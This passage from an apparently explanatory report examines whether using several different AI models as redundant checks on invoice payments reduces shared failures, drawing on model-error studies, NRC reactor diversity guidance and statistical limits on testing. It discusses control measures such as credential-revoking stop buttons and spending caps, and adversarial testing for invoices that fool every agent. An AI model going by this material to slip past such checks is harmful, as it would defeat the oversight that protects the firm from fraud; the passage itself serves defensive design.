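They then compared this measure with the wrong answers the same models gave on ten unrelated benchmarks. After they controlled for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning, more distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122). Once they controlled for the new measure, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer mistakes.

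The researchers also used this measure to pick the 200 diverse groups of five models from 501,942 possible groups. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the diverse groups' majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate on those they did answer.

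A firm can use this method to draw up a shortlist without knowing any right answers. The method gives weaker evidence that a chosen group will be safe. The reduction in cases where all five models gave the same wrong answer was small enough to be due to chance, and the link with shared mistakes weakened when the researchers used two other common compressors. The benchmarks had short answers and involved no agents or tools. The study compared the group with other groups of five, so a firm would still have to check whether the group beats its best single model.

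### What nuclear regulators accept instead

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much diversity is enough without being able to measure it well. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital safety systems, lists identical copies of software among the things that can make redundant equipment fail together. NRC staff don't expect ordinary design analysis to predict how likely such a failure is, so they ask plant owners to assume it happens and work out the consequences.

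That approach goes back to the 1990s. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994, NUREG/CR-6303) has analysts suppose that a shared fault disables every copy of some part of the system at once, then look for parts of the design that need more protection. The method distinguishes six kinds of diversity: in the people who build a system, its design, its software, its equipment, the function it performs and the signals it reads. An agent from another vendor supplies several of these kinds, but it reads the same signals if it consults the same register.

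A later report, NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007), offers combinations of these differences for systems that need more diversity and a method for scoring them. The 2024 guidance warns that the scoring method has no benchmark and should not be the only justification for a design. A firm should be just as wary of a diversity score for its agents, since the score may not reflect how often they fail together.

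Current policy, which the Commission approved in May 2023, makes diversity one option among several (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). Plant owners must show that they can reasonably prevent a shared failure or limit its effects, or that it contributes little to the plant's overall risk. They must add a different system only if the failure matters to that risk and their other measures are inadequate.

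| What the NRC may accept | Counterpart at the payment firm |
|---|---|
| Tests of every combination and sequence of inputs | Possible for a short spending-cap program, impossible for a language model |
| A timer, separate from the software, that puts equipment in a safe state | A bank that rejects payments when the firm's daily confirmation doesn't arrive |
| An operator who can act in time | A clerk with time to cancel the payment |
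| Proof that the consequences stay within set limits | A cap that keeps the largest possible loss below the firm's reserves |
| Evidence that the failure adds little risk | An agent that only sorts invoices into folders |

Under the guidance, two parts of a system don't count as diverse if they depend on the same power supply or memory, or if one maintenance tool could damage both. By that standard, two models would not count as diverse if a single update script could rewrite both their prompts. In one of the guidance's examples, manual controls connect downstream of anything the shared fault could disable. A stop button for agents would follow that example if it blocked their credentials at the bank, but not if it only sent them a message asking them to stop.

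Veil's memo also allows the backup to be equipment below the grade that safety systems normally need, provided it is reliable enough for the job and unlikely to have the same fault. That is a good precedent for using a simpler and less capable check on payments. The comparison is limited because a reactor has a safe state that operators understand well, while an agent halfway through a task may not have one. The policy could also change, since the NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations.

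### What the differences cost

A different agent is often a worse one, and how much that matters depends on how the firm combines the agents. Suppose model A approves 1% of bad invoices and the failures of two copies have a correlation of 0.6. Then 0.6% of bad invoices get past both copies. Model B approves 3%, but its failures have a correlation of only 0.2 with A's, so 0.37% get past both A and B. If that correlation stayed at 0.2, B could approve up to 7.6% of bad invoices before two copies of A became the better pair.

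Weaker agents are much more of a problem in a majority vote. If A votes with two models that each approve 7.6% of bad invoices, and their failures also have a correlation of 0.2, those two are wrong together on about 2% of bad invoices and outvote A. The firm would do better with A alone. As with reviewers, a weaker agent is more useful if it can object than if it has an equal vote.

Comparing the agents' answers adds work and new ways to fail. Tunctürk and colleagues showed how an unreliable voter can erase most of a group's advantage. Even a perfect voter has trouble when a question has several right answers. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where either could safely wait for the other, but all the computers must choose the same train to wait. Developers can force agreement by having the programs vote at intermediate steps, but every step they prescribe further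 limits how much the programs can differ.

Developers can sometimes avoid the voter. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism, so nothing has to compare their answers. Where stopping is safe, two systems can be safer than three. In Bishop's pessimistic calculation, if each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults, three programs have a 2.8% chance of lacking a correct majority. Two programs that stop whenever they disagree are unsafe only if both are faulty, which has a 1% chance of happening. However, each disagreement causes a delay.

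Diversity also takes management time. In one NASA experiment with separate programming teams, the coordinator received an average of 150 questions per team about the specification, compared with 11 in a later project that began with a better specification. A firm with three models would have to adapt its prompt to each, connect each to the payment system and retest whenever a vendor released an update.

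More suppliers give attackers more places to break in. Suppose each model provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches are independent. If a firm sends its invoices to three providers, the chance that an attacker sees them is about 3%, compared with 1% with one provider. But if a payment needs approval from two of the three models, the chance that an attacker controls enough of them falls to about 0.03%. This protection requires that no agent can pay on its own, so the additional agents should have no payment credentials.

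The biggest drawback of adding two more agents may be that the firm can't spend that money on other improvements, such as using the strongest model available, writing better test cases or cleaning up the supplier register. If a single stronger model would halve the failure rate, a diverse group has to cut it by more than half to justify its price.

### Measuring dependence before relying on it

The firm can find out how often two agents fail together by running both on the same bad invoices, in isolation, with the tools and data they will use in service. Testing them on separate sets measures only their individual failure rates. Suppose that, out of 3,000 bad invoices, agent A approves 30, agent B approves 45 and both approve 9. If their failures were independent, both would approve the same bad invoice 0.45 times on average. Bishop calls the ratio of observed to expected joint failures the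 dependency factor, which is 20 in this example.

Although the two agents fail together 20 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict, B still catches 21 of A's 30 mistakes, and the pair approves only 0.3% of bad invoices. The firm should base its decision on the 0.3% figure, which also has a margin of error because it rests on just nine joint failures.

If no joint failures occur, the firm can still put an upper limit on their rate. Suppose the true rate is q. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives

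q ≈ 3/n

With no joint failures in 3,000 invoices, the firm can be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below about 0.1%. One joint failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of invoices tested, and two would raise it to 6.3/n. If two agents fail on 1% and 1.5% of bad invoices, independence predicts a joint rate of 0.015%. Finding no joint failures in 3,000 invoices is consistent with a rate nearly seven times as high. The firm would need 20,000 invoices without a joint failure to lower the limit to 0.015%.

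The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the 3,000 invoices are variations on 50 forgeries, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. If only 30 of them have a forged letterhead, both agents could still approve about 10% of such forgeries despite a clean result, and a fraudster may send only that type. The firm should therefore collect many examples of each dangerous type and calculate a separate limit for each. It should also create rare conditions to test, for example by putting a false account number in a copy of the register, sending contradictory instructions or cutting off one provider.

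Testing the agents against attackers requires a different method, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. The firm could pay specialists to look for an invoice that fools every agent and record how long the search takes. If they find one in an afternoon, the agents are not a serious barrier to fraud. A month without finding one would be encouraging, but the 3/n rule wouldn't apply.

A repair or an update also weakens the evidence. When the firm corrects a prompt after a joint failure, it needs to test the new version on fresh invoices, because the correction may work only on the cases that exposed the failure.

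### Rates too low to test

Testing can't establish the very low failure rates that the most dangerous actions require. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered systems that may fail only once in ten billion hours. On average, one such system would run for more than a million years before failing, and even with 10,000 running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

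Engineers hoped to reach such rates by combining less reliable programs. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If they fail independently, the probability that a majority vote fails is about one in 100 million per hour. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred, so the claim to extreme reliability depends on independence.

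Butler and Finelli show how a long test could give false reassurance. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the programs for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. No practical experiment can show that programs are independent at these rates, although experiments can reveal dependence, as Knight and Leveson's did.

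AI agents ease one part of this problem, because a developer can run thousands of tests in parallel. Showing that two agents both approve fewer than one bad invoice in a billion would take about three billion trials without a joint failure. A large developer could afford the $30 million this would cost at a hypothetical one cent per trial. But nobody has three billion different, realistic bad invoices. If a language model wrote them, the test would cover only the kinds of fraud that model tends to produce.

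For actions that could cause a catastrophe, the firm therefore needs at least one limit whose effect it can verify without counting failures. Engineers can check every path through the short program that enforces a fleet-wide spending cap, but they can't do that for a group of language models, however different the models are.
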